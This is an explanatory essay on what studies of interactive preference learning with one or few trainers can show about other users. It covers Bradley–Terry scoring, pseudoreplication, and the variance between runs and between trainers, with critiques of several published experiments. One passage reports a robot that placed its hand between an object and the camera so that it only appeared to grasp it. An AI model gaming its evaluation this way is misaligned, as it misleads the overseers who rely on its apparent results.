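# What Single-User Studies of Interactive Preference Learning Can Show About Other Users

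## How interactive preference learning works and what its studies count

Interactive preference learning trains a computer system through a person's choices. The system produces two outputs, such as two short clips of a simulated robot or two answers to the same question, and the person picks the one they prefer. The choice updates the system, which then produces new outputs for the person to choose between. The method suits goals that people recognise when they see them but struggle to write down. Someone who wants a helpful household robot would otherwise have to express helpfulness as a numerical formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that such formulas often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but misses its purpose. Most of this research is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a broader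 term that also covers ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback. Researchers have applied it to simulated robots, computer games, image generators and large language models.

Human time is scarce, so many experiments in the field involve very few people, sometimes one person who trains the system once. What such an experiment can show about other users depends on how the training works and exactly what the experimenters counted.

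### From a choice to a changed system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the training loop that later work often treats as its starting point. At first the system behaves more or less at random. The software records its behaviour, cuts the recording into clips of one or two seconds and shows two of them to the *trainer*, the person whose answers steer the learning. The trainer can prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that the clips can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. Each request for a preference is a *query*.

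Reinforcement learning changes the system's behaviour by trial and error. It may need a score for every step of hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. No trainer could answer that many queries, so a second learned component, the *reward model*, provides the scores most of the time. The reward model is a function that assigns a score to any output, and a fitting procedure adjusts it until outputs the trainer preferred tend to score higher than those the trainer rejected. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system to get higher scores from the reward model.

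By now the system behaves differently, and the software draws the next queries from its latest behaviour. The reward model was trained on comparisons between old outputs, but optimisation pushes the system towards outputs that were rare or absent among them. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that good predictions on the old outputs don't guarantee good predictions on the new ones. A system can therefore score highly for behaviour that the trainer would immediately dislike. New queries give the trainer a chance to correct this.

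The software also has to choose which pairs to show the trainer. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models, each to a different random sample of the same answers, and queried the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question. Whatever the rule, the next query depends on the answers so far.

Training is interactive only if the updated system supplies the next outputs for comparison. Some RLHF work is not interactive in this sense. In the standard procedure for language models, as Liu and colleagues describe it, researchers first collect comparisons, then fit a reward model, and finally optimise the language model against it. A *run* is one complete pass through the training procedure, from the untrained system to the finished one.

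### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, the fitting procedure needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all the work in this field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the trainer should choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The formula allows for a trainer who sometimes picks the output they like less.

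Fitting works in the other direction, from answers to scores. For each stored answer, the procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the trainer's actual choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the trainer chose A and 1.31 if the trainer chose B. The procedure then adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all the answers, so a surprising answer moves them more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 73% to 71% and keeps any predicted probability from rising above 95%, however large the gap between the scores.

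The formula also partly explains the interest in uncertain pairs. For a given difference in features between two outputs, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.048 when p is 95%, so a predictable answer gives the reward model little information.

Some limits of the model matter once there is more than one user. Only differences between scores have any effect, so scores of 2 and 1 are equivalent to 102 and 101, and a score of 2 in one person's reward model cannot be compared with a score of 2 in another's. The size of a difference is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues describe variants of the formula that multiply the difference by a number for the person's reliability. A difference of 1 with a reliability of 3 gives the same 95% as a difference of 3 with a reliability of 1, so choices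 alone do not distinguish a person with a strong preference from one with a weaker preference who chooses more consistently. The plain formula also contains only one function r, so fitting it to the pooled answers of many users produces a *population model*, a single reward model that treats them all as having the same preferences.

### Answers, test items, runs, trainers and judges

A study of interactive preference learning can produce several large numbers, and they measure quite different things.

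| Unit | What counts as one | What a larger number helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One reply to one query | What this trainer prefers among the outputs they saw in this run |
| Test item | One task or output on which somebody scores the finished system | How well this one trained system performs |
| Run | One complete pass of the training procedure | How much the result changes when the same trainer starts over |
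| Trainer | One person whose answers steer the learning | How the method fares with different people |
| Judge | One person who only rates finished results | How people receive a result that somebody else steered |

Trainers and judges both look at outputs and say which they like, but judges do so after training has ended, when their opinions can no longer change the result. One person can fill both roles, as when a trainer rates the result of their own training. If fifty judges rate a robot trained by one person, the study has fifty observations of how people respond to that robot, but only one of what happens when someone trains a robot. A study in which fifty trainers each train a robot and rate only their own has fifty observations of the training method and none of how anyone responds to a robot trained by someone else.

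*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the team hired additional contractors, who produced none of the training data, to check how well the model generalised to other people's preferences. These contractors came from the same vendors as those who did produce training data.

Suppose that one trainer gives 900 answers, the number used to train the simulated backflip that Christiano and colleagues demonstrated. That is a lot of evidence about what this trainer likes, but only one observation about what people like. If some people prefer a tight, fast backflip and others a slow, high one, the 900 answers would make clear which kind this trainer prefers but show almost nothing about what share of people prefer each. Nor would the consistency of the answers show whether the trainer is typical, since an eccentric trainer can answer just as consistently.

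Counting those answers as people is what biologists call *pseudoreplication*, which means treating repeated measurements of the same subject as if they came from separate subjects. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, illustrate it with brain weights. A researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than females could weigh five brains of each sex once, or one brain of each sex five times. Both plans yield ten measurements, but with only two mice, any difference might be between those two animals rather than between the sexes, and no later analysis can fix that.

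Their remedy is to distinguish the entity the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about, the entity the researcher independently assigns to a condition, and the entity the researcher measures. The sample size is the number of independently assigned entities. For example, an experimenter comparing two training methods across people might randomly assign each trainer to one of the methods. The sample size is then the number of trainers, and collecting more answers from each trainer does not increase it.

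Data from one person can still be useful evidence. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, argues that the same measurements can be sound or pseudoreplicated depending on the scope of the claim. Repeated measurements of one mouse are legitimate evidence about that mouse, but using them to draw conclusions about mice in general is pseudoreplication. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, go further and defend experiments that take many measurements from a few participants and treat each participant as a replication of the whole experiment. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and it has held up for more than a century.

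Part of the case for single-user studies rests on vision science, where papers often report two or three observers. That practice works because the measurements are precise and, for many visual tasks, observers differ little from one another. Neither condition is guaranteed for preferences. People may agree closely about whether a robot has fallen over but hardly at all about whether its walk is elegant, and one trainer's answers cannot show how closely other people would agree about a given goal.

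### Why the answers depend on one another

One trainer's 900 answers may carry less information than 900 independent ones would, even about that trainer's own preferences. The usual formulas for statistical precision assume that no observation affects another, but in an interactive loop, early answers change the system and therefore the later questions.

Suppose a trainer teaching a simulated robot to walk slightly prefers a long stride to a short one, with a score gap of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this trainer picks the long stride about 55% of the time. If an early query offers that choice, two runs with the same trainer will get different answers roughly half the time. In the run where the trainer picks the long stride, the reward model scores it higher, the robot lengthens its step, and later queries compare long-striding clips. In the other run, the trainer spends the session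 choosing among variants of the short stride. A single answer among hundreds will rarely have so much influence, but smaller effects of this kind add up. The two runs then contain answers about different movements, even though the trainer has the same tastes in both.

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, note that earlier work on the Bradley–Terry model largely assumed independent comparisons, whereas in online learning the accumulated data help determine which pair comes next. Their analysis still assumes that, once the software has chosen a pair, the answer does not depend on what came before. A human trainer who tires, or who adjusts their standards to what they have just seen, would break that assumption too.

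*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses platforms that rank language models by people's votes and use earlier votes to choose which two models to compare next. Pairs that the platform selects often have more influence on the fitted scores. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the voters imperfectly, as it probably does, the resulting ranking can differ from the intended one no matter how many votes the platform collects.

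The correction weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would select that pair, so a vote on a pair with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair that was certain to appear. This works only if every relevant pair has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A training loop that prioritizes disagreement gives many pairs almost no chance, and outputs that the system never produced in a given run had no chance of being compared. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference under these conditions as a largely open problem.

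In practice, a whole run is the smallest unit an experimenter can treat as an independent repetition for a given trainer. Even whole runs are only approximately independent, since a trainer who has completed one may answer differently in the next.

### Four claims that sound alike

A sentence such as "the system learned the behaviour from human feedback" can stand for any of four claims:

1. It worked once for this person.
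2. It would work again for this person.
3. The method would work for other people who train it themselves.
4. This person's trained model would suit other people.

An experimenter can show that training worked once with a single run and a fair test of the finished system. The test needs to cover the variation between test items. A robot may land a flip from one starting position and fall from another, so one impressive video is weak evidence. If a person scores the results by eye, the test also needs to account for inconsistency in their ratings. The claim is modest, but one genuine success is enough to disprove that such training is impossible.

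Whether the procedure would work again for the same person depends on *run-to-run variance*, the spread of results when the same user repeats it. Some of that spread comes from the *seed*, the number that fixes the software's random choices, such as the networks' initial settings, and some comes from the trainer, who will not answer every close comparison the same way twice. The training loop can magnify both. Measuring the spread requires further runs, because testing one finished system on a thousand more items does not reveal it.

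A claim about other people who train the system themselves concerns *transfer of the method*. It depends on *between-user variance*, the spread of true results across the people in a population. One person may answer carefully for an hour while another loses patience after ten minutes, and some people will want things that the reward model cannot represent. Evidence has to come from several trainers, each with at least one run. Run-to-run variance still matters, because if two trainers complete one run each and only one succeeds, the difference may be due to the people or to chance.

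*Transfer of the model* is the separate question of whether a system shaped by one trainer suits other people without further training. Their preferences differ from the trainer's to varying degrees, and a study can test transfer by having them judge the system. With one trainer, however, even a thousand judges can show only how people receive that trainer's model. Showing that models shaped by one person generally suit others requires many trainers as well as many judges.

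Neither kind of transfer implies the other. A method for learning a person's taste in pictures could work for every trainer and still give each one a model that no one else wants. Conversely, almost everyone might be happy with a robot that one patient expert taught to stay upright, even though most of them would have failed to teach it themselves.

A researcher making either claim about other people must also choose what to estimate. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward model should estimate an average preference, the preference of a subgroup, each individual's preference, or some compromise that holds up across all of them. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, describe a similar choice for experiments on the mind. A researcher can estimate the average effect in a population, or test each participant separately and estimate what proportion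 of the population would show the effect. The answers can differ sharply. An average rating of 7 out of 10 could mean that everyone finds the trained system fairly good, or that seven people in ten rate it 10 and the other three rate it 0.

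## Demonstrations with one trainer and one run

The smallest study in this field is a demonstration, in which one person trains one system once and the researchers show the result. The best-known examples are the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Their robots and games are simple by today's standards, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. But the conclusions that a single run can support have not changed, and they depend partly on who gave the feedback.

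### Who gave the feedback in 2017

One set of experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Each task had a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the system during training and used afterwards to measure what it had learned. For most tasks, the trainers were contractors. They read a description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. A robot task took 700 comparisons and a game took 5,500, or between half an hour and five hours of work.

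Christiano and colleagues plotted how the score rose during training with human feedback. For comparison, they also plotted systems that learned from a simulated user (a program that answered queries according to the built-in score) and systems that received the built-in score directly. These comparison curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games, while every curve from human feedback is a single run. The researchers state this in the figure captions but not in the main text, where they compare the curves. They also observed that training on learned scores was less stable and more variable than training on the built-in score, which makes any single run weaker evidence.

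According to the caption for the robot tasks, an author answered the queries for two of them, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm answered the queries for the other six.

On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated user's to equally efficient. Human feedback clearly beat simulated feedback on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". It also did well on the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Qbert the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers' explanations are plausible, but with one run per task, a lucky start or an unusually careful contractor could have produced the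 same curves. On another robot, Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule for answering, so the curve partly reflects that person's working habits. Different contractors could also answer queries within the same run, so a single curve may combine several trainers' answers.

Together, the runs are stronger evidence than any one alone. The systems came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks and learned substantially on most of the games. If each run had only a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of eight or more successes in fifteen independent runs would be about 1 in 30,000. So unless the researchers left out many failures, the method was fairly dependable across these tasks as a group. How dependable it was on any particular task remains unknown.

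In the other set of experiments, agents learned behaviours that had no built-in score. The one-legged Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 queries, and the two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In Enduro, a car learned to keep level with the surrounding traffic, instead of overtaking it, from about 1,300. Each of the robot behaviours took less than an hour of human time. Hopper consistently flipped, landed upright and flipped again. The car stayed level for a substantial part of each game but went wrong when the background changed.

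The authors, who had designed the method, gave all the feedback for these new behaviours themselves. The behaviours had no existing correct score, which is the situation the method is meant for. Outsiders trained the system only on tasks that already had one.

### What one success establishes

The backflip showed that about an hour of choosing between clips can teach a simulated robot a complicated movement. One run is enough to show this, because a robot moving at random would almost never flip backwards, land on its foot and do it again, so training is the only plausible explanation.

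A single failure is much weaker evidence. The system's failure in Qbert, where it got stuck, does not show that the game is unlearnable from preferences, since training might have succeeded with another contractor or seed.

There is also a practical case for demonstrations. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, describes an attempt to get the same backflip without human feedback. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation, with bonuses for things like height. The robot flipped, but much less elegantly than the one trained from preferences. This compares one formula with one trained robot, and the researchers judged elegance themselves. It was still a good reason to take the method seriously, and it took an afternoon. Recruiting fifty trainers before anyone knew whether the method could work would have been a poor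 use of money.

Demonstrations can expose problems just as easily. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. One case like this proves that a system can learn to look successful without succeeding. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

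One success shows almost nothing about how often a method works. If a procedure succeeds in its only run, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from 2.5%, or one time in forty, to 100%. Even this weak bound holds only if the run was the only attempt. If a method works 10% of the time and researchers try it ten times, they have a 65% chance of getting at least one success to film. Papers therefore need to report the number of attempts along with the demonstration.

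It also leaves open for whom the method works, and in this case the only trainer had helped invent the procedure.

### Steering a language model with a few choices

In the 2017 experiments, the reward model began as an untrained network and needed hundreds of answers to become useful. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with code written by a large language model. This method, In-Context Preference Learning, needs far fewer answers because the language model already encodes some information about what running or jumping involves.

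The language model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment. It then writes six reward functions, which are short programs that score behaviour. A reward function for a running humanoid might add points for speed and upright posture and subtract them for excessive force or contorted joints. Reinforcement learning trains a separate robot on each program, and the trainer watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model receives both choices, along with a record of how each part of the score changed during training and a description of how the latest winning program differs from earlier ones. It then writes six new programs. After five rounds, the trainer chooses the best of the five round winners.

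Yu and colleagues count this as 49 queries. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five. Five rounds therefore take 45, and the final choice adds four more. Answering is quick, but each round requires training new robots, so a single experiment with a volunteer lasted two to three days. That is one reason studies like this have few runs.

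The researchers tested the method first with a program that picked the best and worst robots by their true score, and then with people. They recruited seven volunteers aged 19 to 30 through posters on campus, none of whom had experience with the tasks. Five worked on standard tasks and two on a new one, a humanoid jump. The researchers left four of the first test's nine standard tasks out of the test with people, three because the language model could solve them without feedback and one because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether a robot dog was obeying its commands.

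The results for the remaining five tasks are below. Higher scores are better. The quadcopter's score is the negative of its distance from a target, so a perfect score is zero. Each score is the best of five experiments, with the standard deviation across experiments in brackets. Reporting the best of five inflates the scores in every column, and the next section discusses by how much.

| Task | No feedback | Program picks by true score | Volunteers pick |
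|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 (0.32) | −0.0195 (0.09) | −0.0183 (0.29) |
| Ant | 9.350 (2.35) | 12.040 (1.69) | 11.142 (0.37) |
| Humanoid | 8.306 (1.63) | 9.227 (0.93) | 8.392 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 9.476 (2.44) | 13.231 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
| AllegroHand | 23.876 (7.91) | 25.030 (3.72) | 24.134 (6.52) |

The volunteers' scores are higher than the no-feedback scores on all five tasks, yet Yu and colleagues claim an improvement on only three. They don't say why, but they probably treated the gains of about 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand as ties. Ant and ShadowHand improved by 19% and 13%, and the quadcopter's remaining distance fell by more than half. The spread between experiments suggests even more caution, because the gain from human feedback is smaller than the standard deviation of the no-feedback experiments on all five tasks. For the quadcopter, the gain is less than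 a tenth of that standard deviation.

A difference in scoring may have the opposite effect, making the table understate how good the volunteers' robots were relative to the rest. The other two columns score each experiment by the best reward function it produced, while the volunteer column counts only functions the volunteer picked.

In one trial on the Humanoid task, the volunteer had to pick the fastest of six runners by eye. They correctly ruled out two robots that were mostly spinning and two that were slow, but then chose a runner with a true score of 4.52 over one with 5.94, because the two were running in slightly different directions. In the fourth round they again chose the second-best robot. The true scores of their picks still rose from 4.52 in the first round to 6.98 in the last. This is evidence that the method can work despite some mistakes, and only a close look at an individual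 run could have provided it. It doesn't show that most runs go this way, and 6.98 is well below the 8.39 in the table.

It is also unclear how many people trained each task. According to the appendix, each volunteer received "a specific task" and conducted five experiments, "one for each task". Perhaps each person trained a single task five times. Each task would then have only one trainer, and the standard deviations would show how much the result varies when the same person starts over. Or perhaps each person trained all five tasks once. Each task would then have five trainers, and the standard deviations would mix differences between people with differences between runs. Both arrangements produce 25 experiments and could produce the same table, but only the second would be evidence about whether the method works for different people on the same task.

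### Seventeen votes out of twenty

The jumping task is closer to the purpose of preference learning, because nobody has a formula for jumping "like a real human". On its own, the language model tended to produce a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. A program that rewarded leaving the ground would probably have kept this behavior, since it gets the robot into the air. The volunteer rejected it, and in the first round chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds (this task had one more round than usual), the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

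Unlike the backflip, this result needs a comparison, because the language model could already make a robot jump without feedback. Yu and colleagues ran five experiments without feedback, each with six rounds of six videos, and a volunteer picked a favourite from the results. This baseline is fairly generous because the language model had 180 attempts. Twenty new volunteers each saw the baseline video and the video of the preference-trained robot in random order, and 17 preferred the preference-trained robot.

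Chance is a poor explanation for this vote. If each of the 20 judges had picked at random, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sets of votes. Only 1,351 of these, or about 0.13%, contain at least 17 votes for the preference-trained robot. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided vote in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.003.

In the sample, 85% preferred the preference-trained robot, but the share among all such viewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97% (the exact 95% interval), a clear majority even at the low end. If the true share were 62%, a result of 17 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, as would a result of 17 or fewer if it were 97%.

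However, this calculation applies only to people watching these two videos. It treats the judges, but not the videos, as a sample. The judges were a narrow sample of possible viewers: all were between 23 and 28, and 17 were graduate students. With 2,000 judges and the same 85% result, the interval would shrink to between about 83% and 87%, but the comparison would still include only one preference-trained robot. Another run might have ended with the one-legged jump and lost the vote. The appendix prints reward functions from "a trial that successfully evolved a human-like jump", which leaves open how many trials failed to produce one.

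The choice of videos also depended on individual taste. A trainer steered one robot over several rounds, and a volunteer chose the baseline from a large collection. If the volunteer had an unusual idea of a good jump, the baseline would have been easier for the preference-trained robot to beat.

The researchers could have learned more about the method from the same twenty judges by making ten preference-trained robots and ten baseline videos, pairing them up, and showing each pair to two judges. The estimate for any one pair would have been very rough, but the study would have had ten comparisons between training with feedback and training without it. This design would have taken more work, because each preference-trained robot needs days of training and a person to steer it.

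The vote does provide some evidence about transfer of the model, since most of the judges liked a robot that somebody else had steered.

### Researchers as their own trainers

Yu and colleagues used outsiders, but the backflip's trainer was one of the researchers, which probably helps. A researcher knows what the algorithm does with an answer, what typical failures look like and which details of a clip to ignore, and also wants the demonstration to succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that someone who doesn't understand the task well may give less helpful feedback.

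A direct test would give the same task to researchers and newcomers and compare the resulting systems. The nearest evidence here is narrower and concerns how much people's answers change with what they have been told and shown. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game. A van moves around a grid, losing a point for an ordinary move and gaining one for each coin. It gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants recruited online learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long. Because everyone had learned the same scoring rules, the experimenters could examine how people turned a known goal into choices.

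One of two sensible ways to choose between clips is to count the points the van collects in each. Christiano and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry formula assumes this method, since it adds up the scores within each clip. The other is to judge how good the van's decisions were, given where they leave it. A van that turns away from its destination to pick up a coin may collect more points despite making worse decisions.

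Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to an ordinary version of the study or to one that pushed them towards one of these rules. In one experiment, the screen displayed the relevant number for each path. In another, participants learned to calculate that number and practised with feedback. A third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each rule, first in the ordinary group and then in the group pushed towards that rule.

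| Change | People per group | Agreement with points rule | Agreement with decisions rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

People's answers agreed with the points rule 49% to 60% of the time without any intervention, and 75% or more of the time after training. A researcher who built a reward model around the points rule knows the rule before answering the first query, and may well answer more like the trained participants than the untrained ones. If so, the reward model will fit the researcher's answers unusually well, and a demonstration will make the method look easier to use than it is.

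Training also changed people's answers even when they did not fully agree with the rule they had learned. In the same game, participants who had learned the points rule and those who had learned the decisions rule both followed their rule about 75% of the time. But when they rated their agreement with it from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the points group averaged 4.2 and the decisions group 6.3. A trainer who knows what the algorithm expects may therefore supply it even where their own judgement differs.

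The evidence is strongest for displaying numbers on the screen, where the shifts were large and 124 people took part. The evidence from the wording experiment is much weaker. Its significance tests compared several hundred answers per group, but only nine people per group gave those answers. This is pseudoreplication again, and two or three unusual participants could account for a good part of the ten-point shift. A follow-up with ten people per group, in a version of the game with an element of chance, found no significant shift towards the rule each new question was meant to encourage.

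In the wording experiment, the researchers proposed the questions themselves and voted on which would work best. Their choice for the decisions rule had no detectable effect on agreement with the rule. Answers to the ordinary question already leaned towards the rule, which left less room for improvement, but the researchers, though specialists, still failed to predict how newcomers would respond to their question.

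Many newcomers also failed to understand the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who scored too low on a comprehension survey or who preferred a path that ended in a collision with a sheep to one that did not. This removed 19 of 49 people in the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, it removed only one of the 11 people who learned the decisions rule but nine of 19 in each of the other groups, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. A backflip is easier to recognise than a good move in an unfamiliar game, so fewer people would presumably fail to understand that task, but a researcher who is the only trainer cannot find out how many fewer.

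## Repeated training runs and the spread between them

Training the system again with the same person is the easiest way to find out how much of a demonstration was luck. If five runs out of five produce a backflip, the sixth probably will too. More often the results are scores that vary from run to run, and the experimenter has to know how much variation to expect before drawing conclusions from a difference between scores.

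### What changes from one run to the next

The reward model and the robot's controller are usually neural networks whose weights, the numbers adjusted in training, start at random values. The robot explores by trying partly random movements, and the software draws its queries from that behaviour, often by first taking a random sample of clips. In newer methods, a language model may write the outputs or the reward functions, and its word choices are partly random. The trainer's inconsistency adds further variation.

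A seed can fix the starting weights, the exploration and the draw of queries if the experiment runs on the researcher's own machines, though parallel arithmetic can still introduce small differences. It fixes the language model's choices only if the researcher controls how that model samples. Yu and colleagues used versions of GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and repeated each experiment five times, citing the randomness of language models. A seed cannot fix the trainer's answers, so two runs with the same seed can diverge at the first close comparison. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to give consistent preferences from videos, but they did not measure this.

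Researchers also mean different things by "changing the seed". In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of a model that learns to locate items on a computer screen, the seed controlled which 8,000 training prompts the software selected, their order, and the model's random attempts at each one. All three runs started from the same weights. Accuracy varied by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points between runs, depending on the test, but that range excludes any variation from repeating the earlier training that produced those weights.

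Repeating the training of a large model is expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score varies among the last few saved versions of a single run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that researchers can't use this kind of variation to determine how many seeds a claim needs. Verma is surely right about interactive preference learning, because the last few versions of a run all come from the same answers and so contain no information about what other answers would have produced.

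### Ten runs of the same program

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known warning about seeds. It reports ten training runs of the two-legged Half-Cheetah robot that used the same algorithm and settings and differed only in the seed. The robot learned from its built-in score, without human feedback or a reward model. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different methods, and a t-test averaged over the course of training gave p = 0.0016.

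One such split can't show how often this happens. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a sound test at the 5% level would flag about six of them by chance. But it does show that an average of five runs can be badly misleading, and five was a respectable number at the time. Henderson and colleagues pointed to published work that averaged fewer, or that picked the best few of several runs.

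The reported averages were also imprecise. On the Half-Cheetah task, the PPO algorithm scored 3,043 on average, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165. DDPG had the highest average, but its interval, from 3,664 to 6,574, overlapped with PPO's.

### Training noise and test noise

Some of the spread between runs comes from testing rather than training, because the same trained system can score differently on two tests, especially short ones. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a cheap robot arm to put a ball in a basket by imitating recorded demonstrations, and tested some of the trained models twice on the same ten ball positions. The two tests differed by two successes on average. A robot with a fixed 50% chance of success on each attempt would show an average difference of about 1.8, so chance alone could produce most of the difference between two ten-attempt tests.

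A language model's test scores also vary between runs when it samples its answers randomly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of nine models, each repeated 20 times with a different seed for generating the answers. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, even though the models were not retrained. The smaller tests contained so few questions that one more correct answer raised the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points.

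A large test set does not remove the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and compared training data and procedures on a 1,000-question test. They then retrained one version with two new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The test's margin of error was ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7, so training contributed far more noise than the choice of questions. The extra runs invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down.

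Their result comes from supervised training on worked examples, without preferences. Most of the drop in the bad run's score came from one kind of logic question, where the model began answering "unknown" to statements that were true. All three models still reasoned in Greek, at similar length. Whether a behaviour appears may therefore vary much less between runs than the system's score does. A preference-trained robot might likewise hop on one leg in every run but at very different speeds.

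Test noise sometimes matters more than differences between training runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of a software agent. Scores varied between runs by 2.7 to 5.3 points on the tests with 50 to 127 tasks, compared with 1.5 points on the other tests, so the researchers attributed most of the variation to the tests. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three training runs and 0.2 to 1.2 points across repeated tests of fixed models. Researchers can't know in advance which kind of noise will be larger, but they can separate the two by testing one finished system several times and comparing that spread with the spread between separately trained systems.

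A researcher who skips the second step can be confidently wrong. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs for each of two training objectives and measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. The runs that rewarded accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against its own controls, so a researcher who stopped after one run would have found a significant effect whose direction depended on the seed.

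### How much preference training varies

Most of these measurements come from training against answers that a program can check. Fewer measurements cover preference training, and those mostly involve language models that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They leave out new queries and a trainer who might change their mind, so they probably understate the spread between interactive training runs.

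*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares two ways of adjusting a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. Over three seeds, the new method, GAPO, won 38.19% of comparisons with a reference model, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The older method, SimPO, won 33.83%, with a standard deviation of 1.40. The spread across seeds is small compared with the gap of more than four points between the methods.

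*CaveBench* (2026) shows that overall scores can hide larger differences between runs on particular types of question. Two runs of a method called KTO scored 47.8% and 50.3% on a reasoning test. On questions that involved four events, they scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers out of 200. They scored the same on six-event questions. Two runs of SimPO had the same overall score to one decimal place but differed by two points on the four-event questions.

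The spread between runs also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training steps on three language models, with three seeds each. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a reward model, generally made results less sensitive to the seed. Its effect on the variability of a later reinforcement learning stage differed between models. Experimenters therefore can't safely assume that a standard deviation from another paper applies to their own runs.

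Reward models vary in a way that ordinary accuracy figures don't capture. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined 25 reward models that differed in their seeds. They were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data, but diverged on unfamiliar ones. Two models that were pretrained with different seeds, before they saw any preferences, disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. The preference data were not enough to determine which of these reward models was right. Such disagreements matter in an interactive loop because it keeps moving towards unfamiliar outputs.

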